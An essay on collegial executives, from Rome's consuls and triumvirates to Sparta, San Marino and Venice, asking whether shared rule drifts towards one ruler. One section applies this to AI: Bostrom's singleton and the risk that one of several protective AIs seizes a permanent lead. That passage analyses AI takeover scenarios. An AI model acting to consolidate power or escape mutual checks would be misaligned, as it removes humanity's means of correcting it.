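# Collegial executives in history and whether they tend towards single rule

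## What a collegial executive is and how one can end

A collegial executive is a body of two or more people who jointly hold the highest executive power in a state, with no lawful superior among them. The Roman Republic had two consuls, whom the citizens elected each year and who could each block the other's acts. Switzerland's seven-member Federal Council has run the government jointly since 1848. Many other collegial executives were unelected, such as juntas, which are ruling councils usually made up of military commanders. People often set up such bodies because they feared what a single ruler would do. There is a long-standing dispute over whether sharing power this way prevents single rule or only delays it.

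The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that where collegial bodies have held executive authority, the leading member has tended to become pre-eminent, in substance and even in form. His examples are bishops, popes and prime ministers, all of whom did become pre-eminent, and he does not count the councils in which no member did. The economist Gordon Tullock later claimed that juntas also shrink to one man. Testing either claim requires a definition strict enough to exclude bodies that only look like councils, and a way to decide when a council has ended.

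### Councils, cabinets and separated powers

Weber distinguished two forms of collegiality. He saw the Roman consulship as an individual office held in several copies, so each consul could use its full power alone until his colleague forbade it. In the form that prevails in modern times, a decision is valid only if the members reach it together, unanimously or by majority. Webb (2022), in *Collegiality and Religious Authority in the Roman Republic*, describes collegiality as officials sharing duties and exercising "the same, common, or even theoretically equal powers". Colleagues can be equal in this theoretical sense and still command very unequal armies.

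A cabinet under a prime minister resembles a collegial executive, and some political scientists classify it as one. Arend Lijphart (2012), in *Executive-Legislative Relations*, calls every parliamentary cabinet a collegial executive because the cabinet as a whole must make the most important decisions, whereas a president can make them against the advice of his whole cabinet. But he also notes that prime ministers range from pre-eminent to nearly equal with their ministers, and a pre-eminent prime minister controls the decisions the cabinet is supposed to share. A British prime minister can have a minister dismissed. As Weber pointed out, the minister's main weapon is to resign and put the prime minister's own position at risk.

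The wide sense is of little use for a question about single rule, because it includes some governments that one person already leads. In the narrow sense, an executive is collegial if no member is the lawful superior of the rest, as in Switzerland. The Swiss president serves for one year, chairs the meetings and may order precautionary measures in urgent situations, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *The Federal Council*, but is only first among equals. When Martin Pfister became defence minister, Swissinfo remarked that even if he wanted to join NATO outright, neither he nor anyone else in the country could make that decision alone.

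A collegial executive differs from a separation of powers, which assigns making laws, carrying them out and judging to separate institutions. In a collegial executive, several people share the executive function. The United States separates its powers but gives the executive to one person. Switzerland has a collegial executive of seven councillors and also separates its powers, since parliament elects the councillors but cannot dismiss them during their four-year term. Lijphart finds that Switzerland is the only non-presidential system with separated powers among the thirty-six democracies he studied.

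### How equals settle a disagreement

A mutual veto is the right of one member or group to stop a decision of the others. Elpenor's *Relation of the Tribune to the Consul*, a page from an online history of Rome, gives the Roman rule for disagreements between two equal authorities: "the veto prevails over the command". So when the consuls disagreed, nothing happened. This protects well against a rash or usurping colleague but poorly against an invasion. A mutual veto need not make decisions slow, though. Weber exempted this design from his complaint that councils obstruct rapid decision, presumably because each officeholder can act without waiting for a vote.

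Majority vote lets a council act over objections. If a council of n members needs k votes to act, any n − k + 1 members can block a measure. In a council of seven that decides by simple majority, four members can pass a measure and four can block one. If the seven must be unanimous, one member can block everything. An ambitious member must control k votes, including his own, to take over lawfully, so raising k makes a takeover harder but deadlock more likely.

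An odd number of members prevents ties only when a question has two sides. James Wilson made this point at the US Constitutional Convention in 1787 (ConSource, *Monday June 4. In Committee of the whole*). He said courts choose between two parties, but executive questions commonly have many sides, so three members might each back a different course.

Other devices limit how much power any one member can build up. Rotation passes the chair, or the office itself, from member to member on a fixed timetable. With short terms, every member soon leaves office. Roman officeholders served fixed terms and in general could not stand again (Matsusaka 2026). Someone with only a year in office has little time to gather a following.

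Dividing tasks or territory keeps members from interfering with one another. Each Swiss councillor has a department that prepares and carries out business, but the Swiss Confederation's constitution of 1999 leaves decisions to the whole council. Rome went further by separating its consuls, who came to draw lots to decide which of them would govern the city and which would take command in the distant provinces. Alexander Hamilton (1788), in *The Federalist 70*, credited this custom with much of the peace between them. It also left the absent consul in command of an army without a colleague beside him.

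A third-party enforcer is a body outside the council that can punish or remove a member who breaks the sharing rules. It may be an assembly, a court or an electorate, and in some countries it has been an army or a foreign power. According to Weber, equals who clash must either fall back on a mechanical method, such as lots or rotation, or have a controlling agency step in. The alternative to an outside enforcer is a self-enforcing arrangement, which each member prefers to keep because breaking it would leave that member worse off. Every other device, such as a term limit, depends on one of these two. A member who commands soldiers can stay past the limit unless somebody else has more soldiers or his own refuse to follow him.

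### Five outcomes

A council can meet any of five fates:

- Survival: the members go on sharing power in fact, and their successors take over under the same rules.
- Consolidation: supreme power passes into the hands of one member or one outsider, whether or not the shared offices survive in form.
- Fragmentation: the government breaks up into rival powers, by secession or civil war.
- Lasting deadlock: the members block one another and the government can decide nothing lawfully.
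- Lawful abolition: the state replaces the council by its own legal procedure. Hamilton mentions the Achaeans, a league of Greek cities that tried two chief magistrates and then dropped one.

Lawful abolition can look like consolidation because both may leave one person in office, but after lawful abolition that person has not seized power and is still bound by the law. A case may also pass through several of these states, so the path matters as well as the outcome. For example, a deadlock can end in a coup, and a civil war between former colleagues can leave one victor.

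Survival is the easiest outcome to misjudge, because the offices can outlast the sharing of power. Rome went on appointing consuls for more than five centuries after emperors had taken over the government. A better test of survival is whether another member could still stop the leading one without losing his post or his life. Formal rules can also understate a body's power. In law the Roman Senate only advised the magistrates, but Weber describes how its control of finance, and the social class that senators and magistrates shared, made its advice close to a command.

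To tell these outcomes apart and explain why a council met one and escaped another, we need the same five facts about every case. The first is who controls armed force, which may be the council as a whole, its members separately, or somebody outside it. The second is who can remove a member, and whether anyone has ever done so. The third is how the council breaks ties, which shows where a deadlock would arise. The fourth is how long the council lasted, measured from its founding to the day its members stopped sharing power, which may be long before their titles disappeared. The fifth is how the council ended, if it did.

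### One ruler or several

Hamilton wrote his essay in March 1788 to defend the single president of the proposed constitution. He argued that a good executive needs energy, meaning qualities such as decision, secrecy and speed, and that one person has more of these than any larger number. He thought that two or more people of equal rank would quarrel if they were put in charge together, partly out of vanity. People oppose a plan because they had no part in it, and those who were consulted and disapproved feel bound in honour to make it fail. This does limited harm in a legislature, where slowness is often a benefit and opposition must stop after the vote. But an executive has to keep acting, and a dissenting member can hamper a measure from start to finish, which is most dangerous in war. The quarrel may also split the public into factions behind the different members.

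Shared power also hides responsibility. When a decision goes wrong, each member can claim that the others overruled him, and voters cannot tell whom to punish. Hamilton had evidence for this from his own state, New York, where the governor made appointments together with a council. Some of the appointments were scandalous, and the governor and council blamed each other. Weber agreed with Hamilton about speed and responsibility, but thought councils weighed administrative decisions more thoroughly.

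Hamilton also argued, more surprisingly, that a small council does not safeguard liberty. He thought an artful leader could draw its members into a common enterprise, and that their combined influence would be more dangerous than one man's, while a lone ruler at least attracts suspicion. His example was the decemvirs, a Roman board of ten whose joint usurpation he considered worse than any one of them could have managed. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about quarrels, since a council that is too divided to act can hardly be united enough to be irresistible at the same time. But it identifies a real danger that the list of five outcomes omits, because a council whose members oppress the public together has still survived as a council.

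His historical evidence is thin, and he partly admits this when he warns that the experience of other nations offers little instruction. He writes that Roman history records many mischiefs from dissension between the consuls, but he doesn't describe any, and he is astonished that there were not more. He explains the peace by the consuls' common interest in defending the privileges of the patricians, the order most of them came from, and by the later custom of dividing the work. Both explanations imply that a plural executive can stay united under the right conditions.

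The case against a single executive starts from the danger of a bad ruler. In the Philadelphia convention's *Debate of Executive Power (June 1)*, Edmund Randolph called a single executive "the fetus of monarchy" and could not see why three men should lack vigour, dispatch or responsibility. In *Opposition to a Unitary Executive (June 4)*, George Mason predicted that strong powers in one person's hands would degenerate into monarchy. He wanted three executives, from the northern, middle and southern states, as the most effective check on "dangerous and ambitious Men". Benjamin Franklin, arguing against an absolute executive veto over laws, said that the first man in office would be good but nobody knew what sort might follow. An engineer would call a sole ruler a single point of failure, meaning that if he fails, whether through corruption, capture by a faction or a bad succession, the whole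 system fails with him.

Wilson thought that three equal executives would bring endless animosity, and that making them unequal would defeat the purpose of having three. Elbridge Gerry said that in military matters the result would be "a general with three heads". The delegates voted for a single executive by seven states to three, with Mason absent. The vote settled the American design but did not show whether three executives would have continued to share power.

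### Why the question comes up for AI

The same worry about a single point of failure arises over protective AI, a highly capable AI system charged with guarding humanity against catastrophe. If there were only one such system, and it had flawed goals or a small group captured it, nothing of comparable strength would remain to correct it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general problem in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers may fail to solve. But if it goes bad, so does the whole civilisation, because no rival state is left to overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or set a better example. Some people therefore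 propose several protective AIs that would check one another.

Critics reply that rule by several AIs would end as rule by one. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, allows for this even in a world of many powerful AIs, since one could gain a lead by chance and make it permanent before the others caught up. Bostrom's definition of a singleton complicates the dispute because a singleton may contain many independent agents with their own goals. A council of AIs that jointly held supreme power and shut out every challenger could therefore already be a singleton. The remaining danger would be that power consolidated within the council, as it has in some human councils but not in others.

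## Rome: consuls, triumvirs and the four emperors

Romans chose two consuls year after year for at least three centuries before one man took lasting control of the state. Their leaders later shared supreme power through a private pact in 60 BC, a legal board of three in 43 BC, and a college of four emperors from AD 293. None of these later arrangements lasted much more than a dozen years.

### Two equals for one year

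Each consul held *imperium*, the power to command armies and hold courts, which Romans traced back to their kings. Devereaux describes the precautions around this power in *Collections*, a series of essays on ancient history. There were always two consuls, and if one died the voters chose a replacement at once. A consul had to use his veto in person, so one determined to stop his colleague had to follow him around every day.

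The consuls also needed a way to avoid giving contradictory orders. Twelve attendants carried the fasces, bundles of rods that stood for the power to punish, in front of a consul. Within the city, the consuls took turns having this privilege, switching every month. Webb explains that the consul without the fasces could still veto but could not normally begin public business without his colleague's cooperation. One consul therefore had more power at any given time, but the monthly switch made them equal over the year. One scholar has suggested that Julius Caesar invented this custom in 59 BC and that later writers projected it back to the founding of the Republic. Webb disagrees, and treats alternation as what made equal power workable.

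Distance probably did as much to keep the peace between consuls, as Hamilton thought. Beck, Duplá and colleagues note in *The republic and its highest office* that from the late fourth century BC to the late second, almost all consuls left the city within two or three months of taking office. Each then led his own army of about 20,000 men. When two consuls combined their forces, they usually commanded on alternate days, which could end in disaster. In 216 BC Gaius Terentius Varro and Lucius Aemilius Paullus marched together against the Carthaginian general Hannibal. They quarrelled about whether to fight, Varro led the army out on his day, and Hannibal destroyed it at Cannae. Hamilton could have cited this quarrel, but the story comes from a partial witness. The Greek historian Polybius, who describes the consuls clashing all the way to the battle, had been tutor to Paullus's grandsons and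 had good reason to blame Varro.

In an emergency, one of the consuls could name a dictator, a single commander who served for at most six months. According to Brennan, in *Power and Process under the Republican “Constitution”*, six months was notionally the length of a campaigning season, and the power of both consuls could lie dormant while the dictator served. This gave Romans the unified command that Hamilton thought war required, without giving the commander time to entrench himself. They stopped using the office after 202 BC. The general Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived it 120 years later, after winning a civil war. He held it without a time limit, and from then on the title was a cover for sole rule.

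It is hard to say how much the veto contributed to the long peace between consuls. Brennan finds that within the city, colleagues almost never used their power against each other. His one outstanding exception was in 95 BC, when the consul Scaevola vetoed a victory parade that the Senate had voted to his colleague, though the two had no feud. Perhaps the threat of a veto was usually enough to prevent conflict. But the consuls were also seldom in the same place, and Brennan puts most weight on a general expectation of self-restraint, which most magistrates in the city respected until the late 50s BC.

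Roman tradition preserved a story about a council that gave up its veto. According to the story, in 451 BC Romans replaced the consuls with the decemvirs, the board of ten that Hamilton cited, and told them to write a code of law. In the first year, one member at a time held the fasces while the others kept the right to block him, and ancient writers praise the result. The next year's members agreed never to interfere with one another. All ten took the full set of attendants, and 120 men with rods and axes crowded the Forum. At the end of their term, the ten refused to leave. Webb concludes that ancient writers thought the right to overturn a colleague's decision mattered more to successful power-sharing than equal power did. Since the details of fifth-century history are unreliable, the story is better evidence of what later Romans believed about the veto than of how it worked in practice.

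### How old the pair was and who kept it in line

Roman tradition held that two consuls replaced the king in 509 BC, but modern historians doubt it. Beck and colleagues point out that the historian Livy mentions a *praetor maximus*, or chief praetor, which has led some scholars to think that a single magistrate headed the early Republic. The stories about the first consuls also read like legend. Beck and colleagues still think it likely that the leading clans shared power in some form after expelling the king, but the number of magistrates seems to have varied. From 444 BC, for instance, Romans in some years chose up to six military tribunes instead of consuls, and each tribune could veto the others.

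Firm knowledge of a double magistracy begins only with the laws of 367 BC, which opened the consulship to plebeians, the citizens outside the patrician order. Some scholars have therefore explained the pair as a bargain that gave each order one consul. Webb sides with the critics of that theory. Another proposal is that the mutual veto began among the tribunes of the plebs, who protected plebeians against magistrates, and that Romans later extended it to the consuls. Either way, the secure record of the paired consulship begins about 140 years after its traditional starting date.

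The earliest surviving description of how the system worked is in Book 6 of Polybius's *Histories*, from the mid-second century BC. Polybius wanted to explain how Romans had come to dominate the known world in less than fifty-three years, and he gave much of the credit to a constitution that mixed three kinds of rule. The consuls looked like kings, the Senate like an aristocracy and the popular assemblies like a democracy. On campaign a consul had almost unlimited authority, but his soldiers got no grain, clothing or pay unless the Senate agreed, and the Senate decided whether to replace him when his year ended. The people could reject any treaty he made, and he had to account to them for his conduct when he left office.

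In his account of checks and balances, Polybius treats the consuls as a single element, restrained by the Senate and the people as third-party enforcers. He says nothing about one consul blocking the other. If he was right, the consuls were never two equals who kept each other honest without outside help.

Sandberg (2007), in *Polybius on the Consuls*, reports that historians strongly tend to dismiss Polybius's scheme as abstract theory, because the prevailing view is that a few noble families controlled all the main institutions, including the assemblies. Sandberg still values Polybius highly as a contemporary who observed the Republic before political violence broke out in 133 BC. The prevailing view would also help explain the consuls' restraint. A consul served for one year and spent the rest of his career among the families from which his colleague and most senators came, so he had a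 good deal to lose by breaking the rules.

### Commands that outlasted the year

Rome first broke the one-year rule in 327 BC, when the consul Quintus Publilius Philo was fighting far from home as his term ran out. The people voted to let him keep his command. Such an extension did not disturb the balance in the city, because an extended commander lost his *imperium* if he crossed the city boundary. During the war against Hannibal, Rome granted about eight extensions a year. At first the people voted on each one, but in the second century BC the Senate began to grant them by itself.

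Ambitious Romans had a selfish reason to keep extensions short, since every general who stayed on held a post that somebody else wanted. Brennan thinks this pressure from within the ruling class upheld yearly succession. The pressure weakened as Rome acquired more provinces than it had magistrates to govern them. Rome now also had several grades of commander in the field, which sometimes caused problems. In 105 BC a consul and a commander whose term had been extended faced migrating tribes near Arausio in southern Gaul. The consul had the higher legal rank, but the other man came from a grander family and refused to take his orders, and the Romans lost both armies.

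Meanwhile, commanders increasingly enlisted men without property, who looked to their general for land when the war was over. In 88 BC the assembly transferred an eastern command from the consul Sulla to his rival Gaius Marius. All but one of Sulla's senior officers refused to march on Rome with him, but the soldiers went, and he took the city. The people still had the legal power to remove a commander, but they could no longer assume that his army would let them.

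As dictator, Sulla made detailed rules to stop others from taking power as he had. A governor, for example, now had to leave his province within thirty days of his successor's arrival. Yet popular assemblies soon made enormous exceptions for Gnaeus Pompeius (Pompey), the most successful general of his generation. In 67 and 66 BC they gave him commands against the pirates and then against King Mithridates that cut across the normal provinces. Beck and colleagues regard these grants as a precedent of immeasurable consequence. In 55 BC he received Spain for five years and governed it through deputies while he stayed near Rome. This let him take part in politics in the capital while commanding a distant army, which the old separation between office in the city and command in the field had prevented.

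### What Bibulus's veto was worth

In 59 BC the consuls were Gaius Julius Caesar and Marcus Bibulus. Conservative senators had raised money to bribe voters for Bibulus, because they feared what Caesar would do with a friendly colleague. The office was working as designed, since Caesar had a hostile colleague of equal rank to stop him. But Caesar had made a private agreement with Pompey and with Marcus Crassus, one of the richest men in Rome.

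Caesar proposed a law to distribute land. Cassius Dio, in *Roman History, 38.6*, says that Bibulus delayed it with the help of three tribunes and then declared every remaining day of the year sacred, so that the assembly could not lawfully meet. Caesar set a day for the vote anyway. Bibulus pushed through to the temple steps and tried to speak against the bill, but the crowd threw him down the steps, smashed his fasces and wounded the tribunes. Plutarch, in *Life of Pompey*, adds that somebody tipped a basket of dung over his head, and that Pompey had filled the city with soldiers. The law passed, and the next day Bibulus complained to the Senate, where nobody dared to propose a motion. He spent the rest of the year at home, sending out notices that the omens were bad. According to Suetonius, in *The Life of Julius Caesar, 18–28*, some people jokingly dated documents to the consulship of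 "Julius and Caesar".

A veto stops an act only if other people treat the act as void afterwards. In 59 BC the consul Bibulus had only his twelve lictors, attendants who carried rods, to enforce his objection to his colleague Caesar's land bill. The voters wanted the land, the senators were frightened, and the soldiers were loyal to Pompey, who backed the bill.

His obstruction did have a lasting effect, because it left Caesar's laws open to challenge. After the year ended, two praetors called for an inquiry into them and a tribune tried to prosecute Caesar, who escaped because he was away on public service as governor of Gaul. If Suetonius is right, Caesar took great care from then on never to be without protection. When a candidate for the consulship threatened to take away his armies, he summoned Pompey and Crassus to the town of Luca and got them to secure him five more years in Gaul.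 He raised extra legions at his own expense, gave his men slaves and doubled their pay. Having overridden the veto, he had a strong reason not to become a private citizen again.

Pompey became consul without a colleague in 52 BC. Gangs were fighting in the streets, a leading politician had died in the violence, and voters had not managed to elect consuls for the year. Plutarch thinks Pompey had let the disorder grow because the elections were not going his way. Bibulus, his old enemy, proposed him as sole consul. Cato, a stubborn defender of the constitution, supported the motion, arguing that any government was better than none. In the *Life of Cato the Younger*, Plutarch presents the appointment as a calculated choice of the mildest unconstitutional remedy to prevent something worse.

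The Senate left Pompey free to pick a colleague after two months, and later that year he chose his new father-in-law, so his sole consulship was not yet a seizure of power. But it broke the custom of always having two consuls, and Caesar used the precedent when he became sole consul in 45 BC. It also showed how weak the Senate had become at enforcing the rules, since it could now restrain one general only by relying on another. In 49 BC it ordered Caesar to give up his army, and he invaded Italy with it. He defeated Pompey and became dictator for life in 44 BC, but a group of senators killed him that March.

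### A private pact and a triple dictatorship

In 60 BC Caesar, Pompey and Crassus made an agreement that textbooks often call the First Triumvirate. Badian (1991), in *M. Lepidus and the Second Triumvirate*, rejects the name because a triumvirate was a legal board of three and these men held no joint office. Ridley, in *What's in the Name*, calls it a "totally inaccurate name" for an informal alliance. According to Suetonius, the three agreed that nothing should happen in public affairs that displeased any of them. This was a mutual veto, but it was between private persons and no one could enforce it. They got their way through prestige and, where that failed, violence. They had to repair the pact at Luca in 56 BC. Crassus died fighting the Parthians in 53 BC, and by 49 BC Caesar and Pompey were at war.

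Badian describes the triumvirate of 43 BC as a triple dictatorship modelled on Sulla's, with pseudo-legal control of the whole machinery of state. Its members were Mark Antony, Caesar's former lieutenant; Octavian, Caesar's young heir; and Marcus Lepidus, who commanded armies in Gaul and Spain. Appian, in *Civil Wars*, describes how they came to terms. Antony and Octavian each drew up five legions on opposite banks of a river. Lepidus went ahead to a small island in the middle, searched it and waved his cloak to signal that it was safe. The three then talked for two days.

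Antony, Lepidus and Octavian agreed to take the power of consuls for five years and to appoint all the yearly magistrates themselves. Antony received most of Gaul, Lepidus received Spain and the rest of Gaul, and Octavian received Africa, Sicily and Sardinia. Caesar's killers still held the eastern provinces. Lepidus was to stay in Rome with three legions and give his other seven to his colleagues, so that Antony and Octavian could each lead twenty to the war in the east. To please the troops, the three men promised them eighteen of the richest towns in Italy. The tribune Titius then put the arrangement to an assembly surrounded by armed men, which immediately passed it as the *lex Titia*.

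For a time the three triumvirs cooperated closely. They drew up lists of people whom anyone could kill for a reward, and Appian puts the toll at about 300 senators and 2,000 men of the next rank. Some were killed as enemies of a triumvir and others for their fine houses. The triumvirs even gave up their own relatives and friends to be killed in exchange for one another's. This comes close to what Hamilton feared from a small council. But they were united while they had common enemies and were short of money, and their unity did not last long after the war.

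Lepidus had weakened himself at the outset by giving up most of his soldiers. After the victory over Caesar's killers at Philippi in 42 BC, Antony and Octavian divided the provinces again, this time between themselves. Book 48 of Cassius Dio's *Roman History* records that they would let Lepidus have Africa if he objected. The triumvirs' five-year term ran out at the end of 38 BC, and they ruled without legal authority for at least six months. Antony and Octavian then met near Tarentum in 37 BC and gave themselves another five years without asking the people.

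Badian argues that Antony and Octavian left Lepidus out when they renewed the triumvirate. The ancient narratives mention only Antony and Octavian, and Octavian afterwards treated Lepidus as a subordinate. But an inscription from Lepidus's own province calls him triumvir for the second time, and an official list carved a few years later includes him. Badian discounts the inscription as Lepidus's own claim and the list as a record tidied for political reasons. This is plausible, but he admits that the evidence does not allow full confidence.

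In 36 BC Lepidus tried to recover his position. He had come to Sicily to help Octavian against Pompey's son Sextus, and when eight enemy legions surrendered to him he had twenty-two under his command. He then waited, while Octavian secretly courted his soldiers and walked into their camp with a small bodyguard. They drove Octavian off at first but soon deserted to him. Octavian spared Lepidus's life, left him his post as chief priest and took everything else. Antony did not object at the time, but years later he complained that he had not received his half of Lepidus's province and army.

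Octavian and Antony were left with roughly half the empire each, and no one could arbitrate between them. In 31 BC Octavian defeated Antony in the sea battle of Actium, and from 27 BC he ruled as Augustus. Appian writes that the three triumvirs had divided the empire as if it were their private property and then quarrelled, "as was natural". Theorists who model how ruling councils shrink have used this sequence as an example.

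### Diocletian's four emperors

In the fifty years before 284, Roman armies made and killed more than twenty emperors, mostly because troops on any frontier without an emperor nearby soon proclaimed one. Diocletian, a soldier who came to power that year, responded by appointing more emperors. He made his comrade Maximian co-emperor in the west, and in 293 they each added a junior emperor, Galerius in the east and Constantius in the west. Historians call this college the Tetrarchy, or rule of four. The two seniors had the title Augustus and the juniors Caesar. Marriages tied each junior to his senior's family, and laws went out in the names of all four.

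Each emperor had his own court, army and region, the arrangement that had destroyed the triumvirate, yet for twelve years none of them attacked another. Constantius recovered Britain from a breakaway regime, Diocletian put down a revolt in Egypt and Galerius beat the Persians. It is doubtful whether this was a collegial executive in the strict sense, because Diocletian had made Maximian an emperor and had at least approved the two juniors, and all three deferred to him.

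On 1 May 305 Diocletian and Maximian both abdicated, which no pair of Roman emperors had done before. Galerius and Constantius moved up from Caesar to Augustus, and two new men became Caesars instead of Constantine, the grown son of Constantius, and Maxentius, the son of Maximian. When Constantius died at York in July 306, his soldiers proclaimed Constantine. In October Maxentius seized Rome and brought his father out of retirement to help him. Galerius sent the western Augustus, Severus, against them, but Severus's troops had once served under Maximian and changed sides.

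By 308 so many men were claiming to be emperor that Galerius called a conference at Carnuntum on the Danube, which Diocletian attended. Diocletian made Maximian step down a second time but refused to take power again himself. The conference made Licinius an Augustus, but the settlement collapsed when Constantine and a rival in the east refused the lesser rank it gave them. Constantine defeated Maxentius outside Rome in 312, and Licinius defeated the eastern rival the next year. Constantine and Licinius then shared the empire, fought, made peace, and fought again until Constantine won in 324 and ruled alone.

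The timing suggests that the college depended on its founder. Its members fought no civil war while he was in office, and it was breaking up within eighteen months of his leaving. At Carnuntum, with prestige but no army, he achieved little. However, his departure also brought the first test of the succession plan, which had the obvious fault of disinheriting two adult sons whom soldiers were ready to follow. Diocletian had no son, so he had never faced the problem. Even with him at hand, a disputed succession might have split the armies. Some evidence also suggests that the college was in trouble before he left. The Christian writer Lactantius claims that Galerius bullied an ailing Diocletian into retiring and picked the new Caesars himself. But Lactantius hated both men for persecuting Christians and reports private conversations he could hardly have overheard, so most of his account is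 guesswork.

Single rule did not last either. When Constantine died in 337, his three surviving sons divided the empire among themselves, and within three years one of them died while invading another's territory.

### Why the consulship lasted so much longer

The paired consulship lasted about 307 years, counting from the first elections under the laws of 367 BC to the day in 59 BC when a crowd threw Bibulus down the steps. The traditional starting date would add 143 years. Some historians would end the count in 88 BC, when Sulla's army took Rome. The pact of 60 BC held for eleven years at most. The triumvirate had three working members for seven years and two for another five. The rule of four emperors lasted about thirteen years before the first usurpation.

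The formal rules of the consulship hardly changed between the stable centuries and the collapse. In 59 BC there were still two consuls with equal power, a one-year term and a mutual veto. The important changes were in the army and the length of commands. The size of the empire, the wealth a governor could bring home and the level of violence in the city were also changing, and one country's history is not enough to determine how much each contributed. But commanders could defy the Senate far more easily by the time of the collapse. A consul who tried in 216 BC would have led men he had known for a few months, who depended on the Senate for their food and pay. By 49 BC some of Caesar's legions had served under him for nine years.

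## Sparta, Venice, Florence and San Marino

In Sparta, Venice and San Marino, nobody took lasting sole power for about five centuries or more, whereas Rome's paired consulship worked for about three centuries. Florence had stricter rules than any of them. Florentines drew their chief officials by lot and replaced them every two months, yet the Medici family controlled the government for sixty years from 1434 without abolishing those rules.

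### Two kings and five ephors

Sparta had two kings at a time, one from the Agiad family and one from the Eurypontid. Legend traced both families to twin brothers. Modern scholars think it more likely that there was only an Agiad king until the eighth century BC, when four villages merged to form Sparta and two of them wanted a king of their own. The families remained rivals. Each king inherited his office and held it for life, and the two had equal command on campaign. In about 506 BC, King Demaratus abandoned an invasion of Attica he was leading with Cleomenes I, and the army broke up. After that, the Spartans sent only one king with an army at a time.

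Cleomenes later had Demaratus deposed by bribing the oracle at Delphi to declare him illegitimate. A king could not take over his rival's seat, so the throne went to another Eurypontid and Cleomenes gained only a friendlier colleague.

Five ephors, or overseers, elected by the citizens each year, supervised both kings. Each month the kings swore to rule according to the laws, and the ephors swore on the city's behalf to uphold the kings' power as long as the kings kept their oath. The ephors could fine a king, arrest him and put him on trial, and two of them went with him on campaign. Aristotle thought their power so great that the kings had to court them. The ephors were therefore something close to the kings' legal superiors. By the fifth century BC they also did much of the everyday governing, and so ran Sparta as much as the kings did.

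In 241 BC the ephors had King Agis IV executed after he tried to cancel debts and redistribute land. The Agiad king Cleomenes III wanted similar reforms and decided to remove the ephors first. In 227 BC he left his citizen soldiers camped in Arcadia, returned to Sparta with mercenaries and had four of the five ephors killed. He abolished their office and exiled eighty opponents. The Eurypontid king had been murdered not long before, and ancient writers disagree about whether Cleomenes was involved. Cleomenes gave the vacant throne to his brother Eucleidas. Sparta still had two kings, but both were now Agiads and only Cleomenes gave orders.

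The king of Macedon defeated Cleomenes in 222 BC and restored the ephors. The Spartans chose two kings again in 219 BC, but within four years one drove out the other, who was still a child, and ruled alone.

### Six months in San Marino

San Marino, a hilltop republic inside Italy, has had two joint heads of state, called Captains Regent, since 1243. The parliament elects a new pair every six months, and a captain cannot serve again for three years. Either captain can veto the other. After the captains leave office, citizens have a short period to file complaints about their conduct, and a court decides whether to punish the captains.

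For the rest of the thirteenth century, surviving lists give captains for only three more half-years, and only one captain for two of those. Today a cabinet of ministers does most of the governing, so the captains are no longer a collegial executive in the full sense.

They also failed to prevent one-party rule from 1923 to 1943, when the local Fascist party filled both posts. Its leader, Giuliano Gozi, dominated the government as foreign minister while pairs of captains continued to take and leave office on schedule.

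### How Venetians chose a doge

Venice had one head of state, the doge, whom the nobles elected for life. They restricted him so heavily that he could hardly act alone. Six councillors sat with him and could outvote him. On taking office he swore to obey a written list of limits on his power. A commission revised the list before each election, usually adding more limits. After his death another commission examined his conduct and could fine his heirs. *The Most Serene Republic of Venice*, an online history of the city's government, quotes the historian Frederic Lane's remark that the able doges of the century after 1172 accepted these restrictions loyally.

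Early doges had come close to founding dynasties. Mowbray and Gollmann count 43 doges before 1268, and in six cases a son followed his father. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, analyse the procedure that Venetians adopted in that year and used until 1797. It started from the Great Council, an assembly of nobles that had about 480 members at the time, and went through ten rounds:

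| Round | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 members of the Great Council |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 |
| 3 | Vote, with 7 of 9 approving each man | 40 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 |
| 5 | Vote, with 9 of 12 approving | 25 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 |
| 7 | Vote, with 7 of 9 approving | 45 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 |
| 9 | Vote, with 9 of 11 approving | 41 |
| 10 | Vote, with 25 of 41 approving | The doge |

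No family could have two members in the same group. The lots made it hard to bribe the final electors, because nobody could know in advance who they would be. But a lottery alone might have produced a group that few nobles respected, so each small group drawn by lot voted to choose a larger one. The high thresholds in these votes meant that the men chosen had to be acceptable to more than one faction, since any three members of a group of nine could block a candidate who needed seven votes.

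Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, works out how lots and high thresholds protect a minority. She models a simpler election with two factions and a single draw. The lot picks a college of c electors, x of whom belong to the minority, and a candidate needs t votes. If x is at least t, the minority gets its man. If x is no more than c − t, it has no influence. In between, neither side can win alone, and Molinari assumes that the minority prevails in the bargaining with probability x/c. If p(x) is the chance of drawing x minority electors, the minority's overall chance of winning is:

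w = Σ p(x) · x/c (for c − t < x < t) + Σ p(x) (for x ≥ t)

She proves that w never exceeds the minority's share of the whole assembly, so the majority keeps its advantage. She also proves that raising t never lowers w, and that w equals that share when the vote must be unanimous. A higher threshold makes it harder for the minority to win outright but also harder for the majority to ignore it. The minority gains more than it loses because it is more likely to draw few seats than many.

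Mowbray and Gollmann calculated the odds for the full ten rounds, again with two factions. Their formula gives a faction with 40 per cent of a large electorate about a one in three chance of choosing the doge, compared with none under simple majority voting. If the smaller faction had at least 138 of 480 members, the two sides would more likely than not have to negotiate at some point. If a doge shared out rewards among his supporters, a noble could expect to gain most by joining a faction of about three-quarters of the electorate, so the procedure favoured broad alliances.

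Its protection against bribery was mixed. By the same formula, someone who wanted a nine in ten chance of installing his candidate would have had to buy about three-quarters of the voters, compared with just over half under simple majority. But someone content with a one in ten chance needed less than a quarter, which would have got him nothing under simple majority. The draw was also open to attack. From 1328 an official chose the boy who drew the lots by taking the first one he met after praying at St Mark's, so a faction could have trained a boy and sent him to the right place at the right time.

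It is unlikely that anyone in 1268 designed these properties, since nobody yet understood probability. Mowbray and Gollmann think that Venetians found them by trial and error, and that much of the complexity was ceremony, which showed the nobles that everybody took the choice seriously and would accept the result. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, point out that the final threshold of 25 out of 41 agrees with a modern formula for avoiding voting cycles, in which each candidate loses to some other. They argue that this contributed to the republic's stability. Only two of the 75 doges elected under the procedure came from the same family as the doge before them, and in both cases they were brothers. The procedure does not fully explain this, since Venetians had stopped doges from naming a co-ruler in the eleventh century, and no doge's relative directly succeeded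 him between then and 1268.

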